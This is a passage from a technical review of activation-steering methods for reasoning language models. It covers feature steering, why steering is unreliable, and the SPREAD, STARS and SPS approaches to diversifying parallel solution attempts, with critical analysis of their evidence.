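Kayan and Zhang interpret the clusters as different reasoning strategies. However, the prototypes were only 8 to 22 degrees apart, so blending them can change the steering direction only slightly. For example, if two prototypes of length 1 are 20 degrees apart, at (1, 0) and (0.94, 0.34), the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) produce steering vectors of about (4.1, 0.8) and (2.5, 0.6). The activations point 37 degrees apart, but their steering vectors point only 2 degrees apart and differ mainly in length. The method may therefore vary how strongly it steers the model on each problem more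 than which strategy it favours. The clusters could also reflect the topics of the questions, and accuracy scores can't rule this out.

### Steering with a single feature

With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher doesn't need contrasting texts to get a steering vector and can instead add a multiple of a single feature's direction to the activation. Choosing the feature is difficult because there are tens of thousands of them.

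Fang and colleagues choose features by their effects. They first keep only those that raise the scores of words associated with a strategy, which removes more than 99 per cent of the features. They then steer with each remaining feature on 50 validation examples and keep the one that most often produces the strategy. Their five strategies include backtracking, planning and verifying a conclusion by a different method. On competition problems, a panel of three judges found the target strategy more evident in the steered text than in the unsteered text in 76 per cent of cases. The figure was 62 per cent for vectors built by Venhoff and colleagues' method and 43 per cent for instructions inserted into the reasoning.

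Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, chose a feature by the contexts in which it is active. They argue that reasoning models do well partly because their chains of thought resemble a conversation between people with different views. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach. On 8,262 problems, repeated perspective shifts were 21 percentage points more common in solutions from DeepSeek-R1 than in those from DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training, after adjusting for solution length.

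To test whether conversational behaviour improves reasoning, researchers steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the activations at layer 15. For each feature, they used a language model to count how many of about 50 contexts were conversational. From the features that were mostly active in conversation and near the start of a sentence, they chose feature 30939, which is active on words such as "Oh!". Another language model described it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. The researchers added the feature's direction to the layer-15 activation at every generated token.

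The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, steering with a strength of +10 raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and a strength of −10 lowered it to 23.8 per cent. Strengths of +15 and −15 reduced accuracy, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The gain at +10 is too large to be chance. However, a language model marked the answers by whether the result matched the target, so some that broke the rules, such as by using a number twice, may have counted as correct.

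Positive steering also changed how the model reasoned. After adjustment for length, the average solution contained 2.2 more questions the model asked and then answered, 1.2 more perspective shifts and 1.1 more conflicts between perspectives. It also contained 5.8 more checks of a result against the target and 0.9 more instances of backtracking. Using a statistical model that separates the possible routes to higher accuracy, Kim and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the gain to checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The behaviours they measured therefore leave most of the gain unexplained.

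### Is the surprise feature special?

Adding almost any vector might improve a model's accuracy by disrupting an unhelpful pattern, so Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features chosen at random. They tested each on 16 puzzles. The surprise feature improved accuracy much more than the average feature in either group. The conversational features did 4.2 points better than the non-conversational ones.

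The first comparison shows that the surprise feature is better than a typical feature, but it can't show that the feature is unique, because a score from 16 puzzles has a standard error of about 11 points. In the second comparison, the conversational features also had to be active near the start of a sentence, while the others did not. The 4.2-point difference may therefore come from influencing how sentences begin, which could affect the score whether or not the feature is conversational.

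The feature's label may also be wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that other researchers' methods would identify as reasoning features. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated 45 to 90 per cent of these features. For each of the rest, the researchers used a language model to find ordinary text that activated the feature, or a paraphrase of real reasoning that did not, so no feature passed all the tests.

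A simple explanation of the Countdown result is that steering makes words such as "Oh!" or "Wait" more likely, and the model tends to check its work after writing them. Inserting the words without steering would test this. Fang and colleagues made a similar comparison on MATH500 problems that the same distilled model had answered wrongly. The model corrected 21 per cent of its answers when they added "wait" to the end of its reasoning and let it continue, and 33 per cent when they also steered the continuation towards a strategy chosen for each problem. Adding steering can therefore correct more answers than inserting the word alone, at least with this method.

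Kim and colleagues also looked for signs of more varied perspectives inside the model. A language model classified 5,455 of the features as related to personality, such as expressions of frustration, and 15,436 as related to expertise, such as financial concepts. After adjusting for length, steering with the surprise feature activated about 316 more different personality features and about 391 more different expertise features per solution. Activity was also spread more evenly across the features.

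This is weaker evidence of several personas than it might seem. Nearly half of all features are classed as expertise, and a finance feature can become active during an arithmetic puzzle without the model reasoning like a financier. The researchers also read the features at the layer where they steered, so if the readings included the added vector, it could have activated some features directly. Running the finished text through the unsteered model would remove this possibility.

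### Training on dialogue

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether training on dialogues helps a model learn to reason. A larger model wrote 600 dialogues in which two to four characters with different personalities and expertise solved Countdown puzzles correctly. It also wrote monologues that solved the same puzzles in a single voice. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen-2.5-3B on the dialogues and another on the monologues, then trained both with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B.

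| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

A Qwen model with no prior fine-tuning rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent after 250 steps and eventually caught up with the dialogue model. For Qwen, dialogue mainly sped up learning. The model without prior fine-tuning also developed conversational behaviour, although it was not rewarded for it. Its perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as it began to reach answers with fewer of them.

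The dialogues and monologues differed in content as well as in the number of voices. In the published examples, the characters in the dialogue reach 20, notice that they need 32 and recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the answer and verifies it. The dialogue model may therefore have benefited from training on mistakes and corrections rather than on multiple voices. Training a model on monologues with the same false starts would separate the two explanations.

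### More switching is not more approaches

Kim and colleagues count perspective shifts within one solution, while approach-level diversity is measured across separate correct solutions. Either can change without the other. Suppose eight unsteered runs all solve the distance problem by completing the square. After steering, each might begin with algebra, write "Oh! This is a right triangle" and finish with the triangle's area. Every solution would now contain a shift, but all eight would still share an approach. Eight runs with no shifts could also use four different approaches. The counts of personality and expertise features have the same limitation, because they also describe one solution at a time.

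Steering could increase or reduce variety across runs. The same vector pushes every run the same way, which might make them more alike, but more switching also creates more points at which runs could diverge. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether variety rose or fell, because a model that tries more combinations in each attempt will solve more puzzles even if every attempt tries them in the same order.

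Countdown is also a poor test of whether a model varies its approach. If the solver may leave a number out, 25 + 3 + 4 also solves the example, but the same trial and error could produce both solutions. A better test would use problems that can be solved in several ways and count how many of those ways appear across the correct solutions, with and without steering. Methods that push parallel runs away from each other aim directly at this kind of variety.

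### How steering fails

A steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on many inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of inputs, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between sets.

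Comparing the answers to each input with and without steering shows how many right answers steering spoils, which a net gain in accuracy can hide. On Countdown, for example, a net gain of 28 points could mean that steering fixed 30 per cent of the puzzles and spoiled 2 per cent, or that it fixed 40 per cent and spoiled 12 per cent. With long solutions, each puzzle needs several attempts under both conditions, because ordinary sampling also turns some right answers into wrong ones.

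Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the source activations predict how reliably steering works, and a researcher can check both beforehand. The first is how well the individual differences agree in direction. In the two-number example, both pairs of texts differ by exactly (3, 4). If the differences were (7, 0) and (−1, 8), their average would still be (3, 4), but it would describe neither pair well. The second is how clearly the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector.

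The test format can also distort the effect of steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, reports that Tan and colleagues traced part of steering's unreliability to models favouring particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". They also found weaker effects when the prompt contained other instructions. Researchers can check for these problems by swapping the answer labels and testing with new prompts.

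Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent. The model may repeat itself, switch languages or keep writing until it reaches the token limit. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3 models to express less doubt by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. On hard competition problems, a vector as long as the activation made the 1.7-billion-parameter model switch into Chinese in 37 per cent of attempts. A vector twice as long as the activation made the 235-billion-parameter model reach the token limit in 39 per cent of attempts. Fang and colleagues deal with this by starting at a high strength and lowering it until the repetition stops.

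At lower strengths the damage may be harder to see, so researchers compare the vector with random vectors of the same magnitude. On MATH-500, Vitenko's vector shortened the output by 31 per cent, while random vectors lengthened it by 5 to 8 per cent. The vector's magnitude alone therefore doesn't explain the shortening. But Vitenko's vector also lowered accuracy by 3 points overall and by 8 points on the hardest problems, perhaps because some of the checks it removed were useful.

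A random vector is a fair control only at moderate strengths. Vitenko tested single interventions at a quarter of the usual strength, because at higher strengths even the control interventions suppressed doubt. The vectors for adding doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 9 to 35 per cent. With a random vector, the share was 6.5 per cent.

Steering can also change a model's wording without changing its approach. To check for this, Fang and colleagues compared steering with their features to directly raising the probability of words associated with each strategy. In one example, the model was testing values of a number m. Raising the probability of "another" made it write that it would check another value of m, as it was already doing, while steering with a feature made it look for a different approach. On competition problems, raising word probabilities produced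 the target strategy in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for steering with features.

A model can also keep the behaviour after the phrasing disappears. Vitenko banned the words that usually introduce doubt, and in one example the model kept checking its work, but in Chinese. Counting words such as "wait" would have wrongly suggested that the ban had stopped the checking.

Fang and colleagues conclude that their features encode more than keywords. However, their main experiments steer at the last layer, where only rescaling and the conversion to token scores remain. Steering a feature there can directly change only the probabilities of the next token, though it does so across the whole vocabulary. This can still change the model's approach, because each token it generates becomes part of its input. To tell whether the approach has changed, a judge must compare the mathematical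 steps of the steered and unsteered solutions and ignore announcements such as "let me try another approach".

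## Steering parallel attempts away from each other

A vector that encourages backtracking pushes every run in the same direction. To make eight runs differ from one another, each run needs its own push, and the right push depends on what the other seven are doing. Khanh and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, SPREAD, in November 2025. It requires no contrasting texts and no training, only the activations of the runs in progress:

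1. Start N solutions to the same problem with ordinary sampling.
2. After 100 tokens, collect the latest activation of each run at the model's last layer.
3. Choose one vector of a set length for each run, so that the shifted activations span as large a volume as possible.
4. Add each run's vector to its activations at every following token.
5. Choose new vectors at tokens 600, 1,100 and 1,600. Solutions stop at 2,048 tokens at the latest.

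### The volume objective

Two activations span a parallelogram. If they point in nearly the same direction, the parallelogram is thin and its area is close to zero. Let x₁ and x₂ be the activations after the shift. The squared area is

|x₁|²|x₂|² − (x₁ · x₂)²

With more runs, the area becomes a volume. SPREAD adds up the squared volumes for every subset of the runs. For two runs, the subsets are the empty set, which counts as 1, each run alone, which contributes its squared length, and the pair. The sum simplifies:

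1 + |x₁|² + |x₂|² + |x₁|²|x₂|² − (x₁ · x₂)² = (1 + |x₁|²)(1 + |x₂|²) − (x₁ · x₂)²

The right-hand side is the determinant of I + G. G is the Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between all pairs of activations, and I is the identity matrix, which adds 1 to each diagonal entry.

The same identity holds for any number of runs. Each column of I + G is the sum of a column of I and a column of G. A determinant is linear in each column, so det(I + G) splits into one term for every way of choosing I's or G's column at each position. The term that uses G's columns for some subset of runs and I's columns for the rest equals the determinant of G restricted to that subset, which is the subset's squared volume. *Rates of estimation for determinantal point processes* (2017) gives the identity for all square matrices. With eight runs, one 8 × 8 determinant replaces a sum over 256 subsets. SPREAD maximises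 log det(I + G), which reaches its maximum at the same place as the determinant.

Suppose two runs have activations (2, 0) and (2, 0.2), and SPREAD shifts them by (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). They move to (2, −0.5) and (2, 0.7).

| Subset | Squared volume before | Squared volume after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither run | 1 | 1 |
| First run | 4 | 4.25 |
| Second run | 4.04 | 4.49 |
| Both runs | 0.16 | 5.76 |
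| Sum | 9.2 | 15.5 |

The determinants match these sums: 5 × 5.04 − 4² = 9.2 before the shift and 5.25 × 5.49 − 3.65² = 15.5 after it. Most of the increase comes from the pair, whose area grows from 0.4 to 2.4.

Volume also depends on length, so lengthening both activations by 0.5 without changing their directions would raise the determinant to 13.9. The best shifts of length 0.5 both lengthen and separate the activations, raising the determinant to about 17.5.

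Khanh and colleagues sum over subsets to avoid solutions in which most runs stay close together while one moves far away. But with activations of realistic length, the smaller subsets add little to the sum. For example, two perpendicular activations of length 100 contribute 10,000 each alone and 100 million as a pair.

### How far the vectors push

SPREAD keeps its vectors short by fixing their squared length at C|h|/p, where |h| is the activation's length, p is the number of entries in it and C is a setting. The models in the experiments have p = 1,536. Assuming an activation of length 100, C = 10 gives a squared length of 0.65 and a shift of about 0.8, while C = 1 gives a shift of about 0.26. Even the larger shift is less than 1 per cent of the activation's length and can turn it by at most half a degree.

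Khanh and colleagues prove that the best vectors always have the maximum permitted length, so the algorithm searches for each one on the surface of a sphere. Each vector starts out pointing away from the average of all the runs' activations, with a little random noise added. The algorithm then adjusts the vectors one at a time, 20 times each, moving them along the sphere in the direction that increases the volume fastest. Khanh and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

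The step size in that proof is extremely small, below 1/320,000 for eight activations of length 100. The gradient it multiplies is never longer than 1, so twenty steps move a vector by less than 0.0001, which turns a vector of length 0.8 by less than a hundredth of a degree. The experiments set their step sizes according to the proof, so the vectors probably stay almost exactly where they started, and SPREAD may do little more than push each run away from the average. The shifts in the worked example are starting vectors of this kind.

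SPREAD chooses vectors quickly. For 32 runs, this took under 1.8 seconds on artificial activations with 16,384 entries, the same number as in the largest Llama 3.1 model, and SPREAD does it at most four times per solution.

### Results on three mathematics tests

Khanh and colleagues tested SPREAD at five temperatures on Qwen2.5-1.5B and on a version of the same size trained for mathematics. They used GPT-4.1-mini to count the different solutions to each problem. At a temperature of 0.8, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 54.2 per cent of MATH500 using SPREAD with C = 10, compared with 51.4 per cent using ordinary sampling. The count of different solutions rose only slightly, from 2.97 to 3.05. The accuracy gain is 14 problems out of 500, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points if the two scores are treated as independent.

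Averaging over the five temperatures gives a steadier picture:

| Model and test | Solved at least once: sampling, C = 1, C = 10 | Different solutions: sampling, C = 1, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 51.1%, 52.4%, 52.6% | 2.87, 2.86, 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 26.3%, 26.8%, 26.4% | 5.54, 5.53, 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME24 | 4.0%, 7.3%, 6.0% | 4.56, 6.27, 6.18 |
| Mathematics version, MATH500 | 84.2%, 84.3%, 84.3% | 1.83, 1.81, 1.83 |
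| Mathematics version, OlympiadBench | 50.2%, 50.4%, 49.9% | 4.13, 4.13, 4.12 |
| Mathematics version, AIME24 | 19.3%, 24.7%, 23.3% | 4.47, 6.33, 6.39 |

On the two large tests, SPREAD changed the number of different solutions by at most 0.02. The most consistent gain in accuracy was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where both settings did better than sampling at all five temperatures. This may be a small real effect, but it can't come from a greater number of different solutions, because the judge found no increase.

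Results on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 harder problems, were mixed even for that model. At a temperature of 0.8, SPREAD with C = 10 solved 27.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 25.9 per cent for sampling. At 0.6, SPREAD solved 28.3 per cent and sampling solved 29.3 per cent.

The apparent gains in variety all come from AIME24, where the baseline counts for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version vary erratically with temperature. Six of the ten baseline counts across both models lie between 2.97 and 3.67, and the other four lie between 5.53 and 6.67. All twenty SPREAD counts lie between 5.17 and 7.03, and SPREAD's advantage nearly disappears where the baseline count is in the higher range. Perhaps the lower baseline counts occurred because the judge received fewer solutions, but this is only a guess.

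Even with a stable baseline, the AIME24 counts would be a poor measure of how many approaches the model tried. The judge counted wrong solutions as well as correct ones, and Qwen2.5-1.5B failed on more than 90 per cent of the problems, so most of its "different solutions" were wrong. The judge was also instructed to treat solutions as different when only their steps or structure differed. The average accuracy gains on AIME24 amount to between 0.5 and 1.5 problems out of 30, from a single random seed.

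None of the experiments, including those in the appendix, steers with random vectors of the same length. Disturbing the runs in any direction could therefore produce the same small gain on MATH500.

In the appendix, Khanh and colleagues directly tested the link between volume and variety. For each question, they generated 16 steered solutions, drew ten sets of eight from them and compared each set's volume with the judge's count of different solutions. Sets with a larger volume had higher counts. An increase of 1 in the logarithm of the determinant, summed over the points of intervention, multiplied the odds that a response was unique by about 2.4. The association is strong (3.6 standard errors), but it doesn't show that pushing activations apart leads to different solutions, because a run that has started a different calculation will have different activations anyway. The same uncertainty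 about cause applies to training methods that reward novel hidden states.

### What steering at the last layer can change

SPREAD may change so little partly because it adds its vectors to the last layer's output. As with the last-layer features of Fang and colleagues, only rescaling and the conversion to token scores come after that point. Attention at later positions doesn't read the last layer's output, so the added vector can affect the rest of the solution only by changing the next token.

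Apart from the small effect of rescaling, adding the same vector always changes a given token's score by the same amount. SPREAD therefore gives each run slight preferences among tokens that stay fixed for 500 tokens. In the earlier example with "Substitute" and "Draw", adding 0.2 to the score of "Draw" raises its probability from 12 to 14 per cent at a temperature of 1. This could occasionally send a run towards geometry, but the vector can't help the model work out a geometric solution that its earlier layers have not prepared. The rescaling also removes any increase in length, so the part of the objective that rewards longer activations achieves nothing there.

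Timing is another limitation. By token 100, a solution to the distance problem could already have substituted for y and begun to complete the square. The vectors then reflect whatever each run is writing at that moment, such as a digit or a connecting word, and they remain in place long after the runs have moved past that point.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined the effects of last-layer vectors trained with reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, such a vector worked mainly by making opening tokens such as "To" or "Step" more likely. Starting the solution with one of these tokens recovered much of the vector's improvement in Qwen and a smaller part in Llama. SPREAD can't benefit this way because it starts too late to affect the opening.

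Steering vectors added earlier in the model can do more than make particular words more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector from layer 10 caused backtracking even though it did not directly raise the scores of words such as "Wait". Vectors from later layers raised those scores but steered the model less well. Venhoff and colleagues likewise found that their vectors had the largest effect on the model's predictions in the middle layers.

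Khanh and colleagues tried SPREAD at every layer from 1 to 28, but only on the 30 problems of AIME24. With so few problems, which of the 28 layers scored best would depend mostly on chance.

### Perpendicular vectors at every token

In January 2026, largely the same group published STARS, which changes almost every part of this design. Zhu and colleagues add their vectors to the outputs of the attention heads at a single layer, usually well before the last, and choose new vectors at every token. Each run gets a different vector, and all the vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. The objective is now the volume spanned by all the runs together and no longer includes the smaller subsets.

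STARS first finds directions perpendicular to all the current activations, which is easy because activations have over a thousand entries and there are at most 20 runs. With two extra zeros, the two activations from the earlier example become (2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0.2, 0, 0). Adding (0, 0, 0.5, 0) to the first and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) to the second leaves their dot product at 4 but adds 0.25 to each squared length. The squared area rises from 0.16 to 4.25 × 4.29 − 4² = 2.23.

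The algorithm then makes one adjustment. It moves each vector towards its own run's activation and restores the right angles and equal lengths. The size of the step comes from a formula:

step = Σxᵢ / (2Σxᵢ²), where xᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + α)

Here α is the squared length of the steering vectors, and the singular values σᵢ measure how far the set of activations extends along each of its main directions. A full search with 100 adjustments took 1.2 seconds for eight activations of 1,024 entries, far too slow to repeat at every token. The single step took 0.015 seconds and came within about 2 per cent of the full search's result.

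STARS also steers much more strongly than SPREAD. It sets α to C times the square of the largest singular value. That singular value is at least the length of the longest activation, so with C = 0.5, each steering vector is at least 0.7 times as long as the longest activation. If 20 runs have nearly identical activations, each vector is about three times as long.

Attention heads seem to tolerate strong steering better than other parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues compared steering the heads with steering the feed-forward output in Gemma-1.1-2B, using the programming test described below at a temperature of 1. Steering the feed-forward output raised the score to 34 per cent at C = 0.1, but the score fell to almost zero at C = 0.5. Steering the heads gave 10 per cent at C = 0.1 and 35 per cent at C = 0.5.

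To choose a layer, they tried each one on a tenth of the data. The best was layer 3 of 18 in Gemma and layer 6 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B, counting from zero. SPREAD uses the final layer, which ranked last in Qwen.

### Tests for programs and ideas for research

The main experiment with STARS uses TestEval, in which a model writes tests for short programs. The model wrote 20 tests for each program, and the score is the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. At a temperature of 1, STARS raised Qwen3-1.7B's coverage from 60 per cent with ordinary sampling to 91 per cent. At 0.2, it raised coverage from 5 to 91 per cent. STARS was not tested on mathematics.

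These gains reflect more than variety, because most of the tests from ordinary sampling didn't run at all. The appendix helps to separate the causes with two controls. One adds random vectors, and the other pushes each run away from the average activation, much as SPREAD does at its starting point. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B, with every method at its 0.5 setting, are:

| Method | Tests that run, temperature 0.2 | Lines covered, temperature 0.2 | Tests that run, temperature 1 | Lines covered, temperature 1 |
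|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.7% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 60.0% |
| Random vectors | 12.3% | 58.4% | 15.7% | 71.7% |
| Away from the average | 63.0% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 74.3% |
| STARS | 41.8% | 91.4% | 41.9% | 91.1% |

Random vectors alone produced about 60 per cent of STARS's gain in coverage at the lower temperature and about 40 per cent at the higher one. A program needs only one working test to score, so almost any disturbance helps when 20 nearly identical tests all fail in the same way. STARS covered more lines than pushing away from the average did, even though it produced fewer working tests, which is the best evidence that it adds useful variety.

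In Gemma, by contrast, random vectors hardly helped. At a temperature of 1, they covered 6.5 per cent of lines, compared with 5.4 per cent for ordinary sampling and 34.8 per cent for STARS. Ordinary sampling covered at most 12.5 per cent at any temperature up to 2, while STARS reached 40 per cent at its best. However, when Gemma used STARS, only about 4 per cent of the tests it wrote ran, and the share with valid syntax fell from 90 to 80 per cent.

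The controls may not have been applied at the same strength as STARS. In STARS the setting determines the squared length of a vector, but in the control that pushes away from the average it is the length. The tables also contain errors. For example, Qwen's results with C = 0.1 are the same at a temperature of 0.8 as at 1 in all nine columns, and Gemma's coverage with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 is 5.4 per cent in one table and zero in another.

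In the second test, LiveIdeaBench, a model generates research ideas from a keyword. Zhu and colleagues generated four ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how different the four were on a scale called fluency. For "periodic table", ordinary sampling produced four versions of an interactive periodic-table app. STARS produced one such app, a system for predicting reactions, a table of quantum states, and a scheme for matching medical treatments to genes "based on the periodic table's structure". The last idea differs from the others, but it's hard to see how it would work.

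Repeating the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds gave the following averages for STARS with C = 0.5:

| Temperature | Fluency: sampling | Fluency: STARS | Originality: sampling | Originality: STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 5.83 | 5.56 |
| 1 | 5.27 | 5.75 | 6.01 | 5.75 |

Steering nearly doubles fluency at the low temperature, but raising the temperature to 1 without steering increases it slightly more. Steering improves on that stronger baseline by about half a point out of 10 and makes individual ideas a little less original. A control using random vectors with C = 0.1 again provided part of the benefit. In a separate run at a temperature of 0.2, it raised fluency from 2.61 to 3.27, while STARS reached 3.89. At a temperature of 0.6, the random vectors did better than STARS, scoring 4.83 against 4.57.

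In a simpler experiment, the model had to roll a die. With ordinary sampling, it gave 2 and 3 a combined probability of 86 per cent. Very strong steering (C = 7) spread the probability more evenly, but it still ranged from 3 per cent for a 6 to 36 per cent for a 1.

STARS adds little to the running time in most cases. The time per question rose from 9.0 to 10.0 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B on TestEval and from 4.2 to 4.3 seconds for Llama-3.2-3B on LiveIdeaBench. The largest increase was from 3.0 to 5.0 seconds, for Qwen2.5-3B on LiveIdeaBench.

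Neither evaluation shows whether STARS would produce different approaches to a mathematics problem. Two program tests can run different lines because they use different inputs, and research ideas don't have to reach the same correct answer. STARS also picks new random starting directions for every token, so part of each push resembles noise. A run may need a longer-lasting push to stay with an unfamiliar approach for several hundred tokens.

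### Steering towards progress

Pushing runs apart won't necessarily move them somewhere useful. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this with SPS, a method that learns in advance which steering directions lead to productive steps. SPS intervenes only where the model's next output is uncertain.

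SPS measures uncertainty at the start of each paragraph of reasoning by calculating the entropy of the next-token probabilities, using the same formula as the Shannon index. Entropy is 0.69 if the next token is equally likely to be "Substitute" or "Draw", and about 0.10 if the split is 98 to 2. SPS treats the most uncertain fifth of paragraph openings as points where the reasoning could branch.

The preparation has five steps:

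1. The model solves 200 mathematics problems, and the researchers find the uncertain paragraph openings in its solutions.
2. At each of these points, the model writes 32 possible next paragraphs at a temperature of 1.2. Near-duplicates are removed.
3. GPT-5.6 labels a paragraph positive if it is sound and makes substantial progress, and negative if it is wrong, repetitive or unproductive. The method ignores paragraphs that fall in between.
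4. For each positive paragraph, the researchers average its activations and subtract the average for the negative paragraphs at the same point.
5. They group the points by the activation of the last token before the new paragraph, which gives 8 to 10 groups depending on the model. Within each group, they cluster the differences from step 4 into 4 to 8 steering vectors.

When the model solves a new problem and reaches an uncertain point, SPS finds the group with the most similar activation and picks one of that group's vectors at random. It adds this vector at every token of the next paragraph. The vectors have length 1, and SPS multiplies them by a strength between 0.5 and 1 that grows with the uncertainty. For example, an entropy at the 90th percentile, halfway through the top fifth, gives a strength of 0.75.

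Unlike SPREAD and STARS, SPS doesn't coordinate the runs, so any variety comes from the random choice of vectors. If four runs reach the same point in a group with six vectors, there is only a 28 per cent chance that they all receive different ones, although each run draws again at its next uncertain point.

Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems. Their comparisons include DIPPER, which varies a general instruction in the prompt, and LED, which samples from less certain predictions made at intermediate layers. The table shows pass@4, averaged over the six sets:

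| Model | Ordinary sampling | DIPPER | LED | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 71.4% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 78.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

Three of the six sets have only 30 problems each, but they count as much as the others in the average and account for most of its gain. The larger sets show smaller improvements. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-4B rose from 83.4 to 86.4 per cent, or 20 more problems out of 675. SPS had the highest pass@4 for all four models on all six sets, which would be unlikely if the gains were only noise.

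The vectors all came from mathematics problems, but they also helped with other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, pass@4 rose from 70.7 to 76.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 65.2 to 68.8 per cent on programming problems. It barely changed on commonsense questions, where the model already scored above 96 per cent.

These results are stronger than those for SPREAD, but they don't show that the runs used more approaches. SPS also raised the average accuracy of a single attempt, from 65.9 to 69.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B, and small improvements like this can have a large effect on pass@4. If four independent attempts at a hard problem each succeed 5 per cent of the time, at least one succeeds 19 per cent of the time. If each succeeds 8 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 28 per cent, even if every correct solution takes the same approach. Zhang and colleagues do not count approaches.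 They present two solutions as examples, and in the title of one they describe it as avoiding an incorrect merging of cases, which is the correction of an error.

DIPPER is also a weak stand-in for prompting. Its seven instructions include "Answer this question as a scientist would", and none names a method for the problem at hand, so the comparison doesn't show how SPS would perform against prompts that contain a plan. SPS benefits from GPT-5.6's judgement about which steps are productive. Two doctoral students both accepted 86.5 per cent of a sample of 200 labels, but they saw GPT-5.6's justification for each label as they reviewed it, which may have made them more likely to agree.

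To find out which parts of SPS matter, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

- In place of several vectors per group, they used one vector that combined them all.
- They shuffled the groups, so that the vectors no longer matched the model's current activation.
- They steered at the start of every paragraph, whether or not the model was uncertain.
- They used the same strength everywhere.

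All four changes lowered average pass@4 over nine tests. Shuffling the groups lowered it most, by up to 5 per cent in relative terms for Qwen3-1.7B, so a vector's effect seems to depend on when in the reasoning it is added. None of the changes substitutes random vectors, which would show how much of the gain comes from the direction of progress.

SPS worked best at layers 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the model and less well closer to the end. A probe can identify a suitable layer beforehand, because the layers where it best separated productive from unproductive paragraphs were also the best ones to steer.

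Once the vectors exist, SPS adds almost no time or memory. For Qwen3-4B on AIME24, it generated tokens 1.8 per cent more slowly but used 3.1 per cent fewer of them, so the average time per solution fell from 15.5 to 15.3 seconds. About 50 vectors take up less than 300 kilobytes. Most of the work is in the preparation, because GPT-5.6 has to label many candidate paragraphs for each new model. Gains levelled off at about 200 preparation problems. With fewer problems, pass@4 suffered more than single-attempt accuracy, possibly because a larger collection supplies more varied directions. Counting the different approaches among equal numbers of correct solutions would test this directly.

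## What steering can reach that a prompt cannot

A prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, while a steering vector can contain any numbers. Steering might therefore put a model into internal states that no prompt produces, and those states might lead to approaches that no prompt brings out. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering does produce states that no prompt can, but their theorem doesn't settle whether a prompt could still bring out the same approaches.

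### Why no prompt gives exactly the same activation

The proof extends the earlier result that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. It has three steps:

1. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and maximum input length are both limited. At any layer, these prompts produce isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and almost all of the space lies between the points.
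2. Take one steered prompt and one ordinary prompt that might match it. The argument for two ordinary prompts applies to this pair too, because a steering vector built from average activations is also a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Mishra and colleagues supply the one example the argument needs, a choice of weights for which the two activations differ. The chance of a match is therefore zero.
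3. Adding up a probability of zero over every possible prompt still gives zero, so almost surely no prompt matches.

In the earlier two-number example, steering moved an activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5). A prompt would match this only if it produced exactly (5, 5), so even (5, 5.0001) would not count.

A steered activation can easily match a prompted one if the steering vector comes from a single pair of prompts. Suppose the vector is the colon's activation with "use geometry" in the prompt minus its activation without it. Adding this vector to the colon's activation in the run without the instruction gives exactly the activation from the run with it. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts on each side of the contrast. Mishra and colleagues also prove that if a vector produces a match at one token, the match almost surely disappears at the next.

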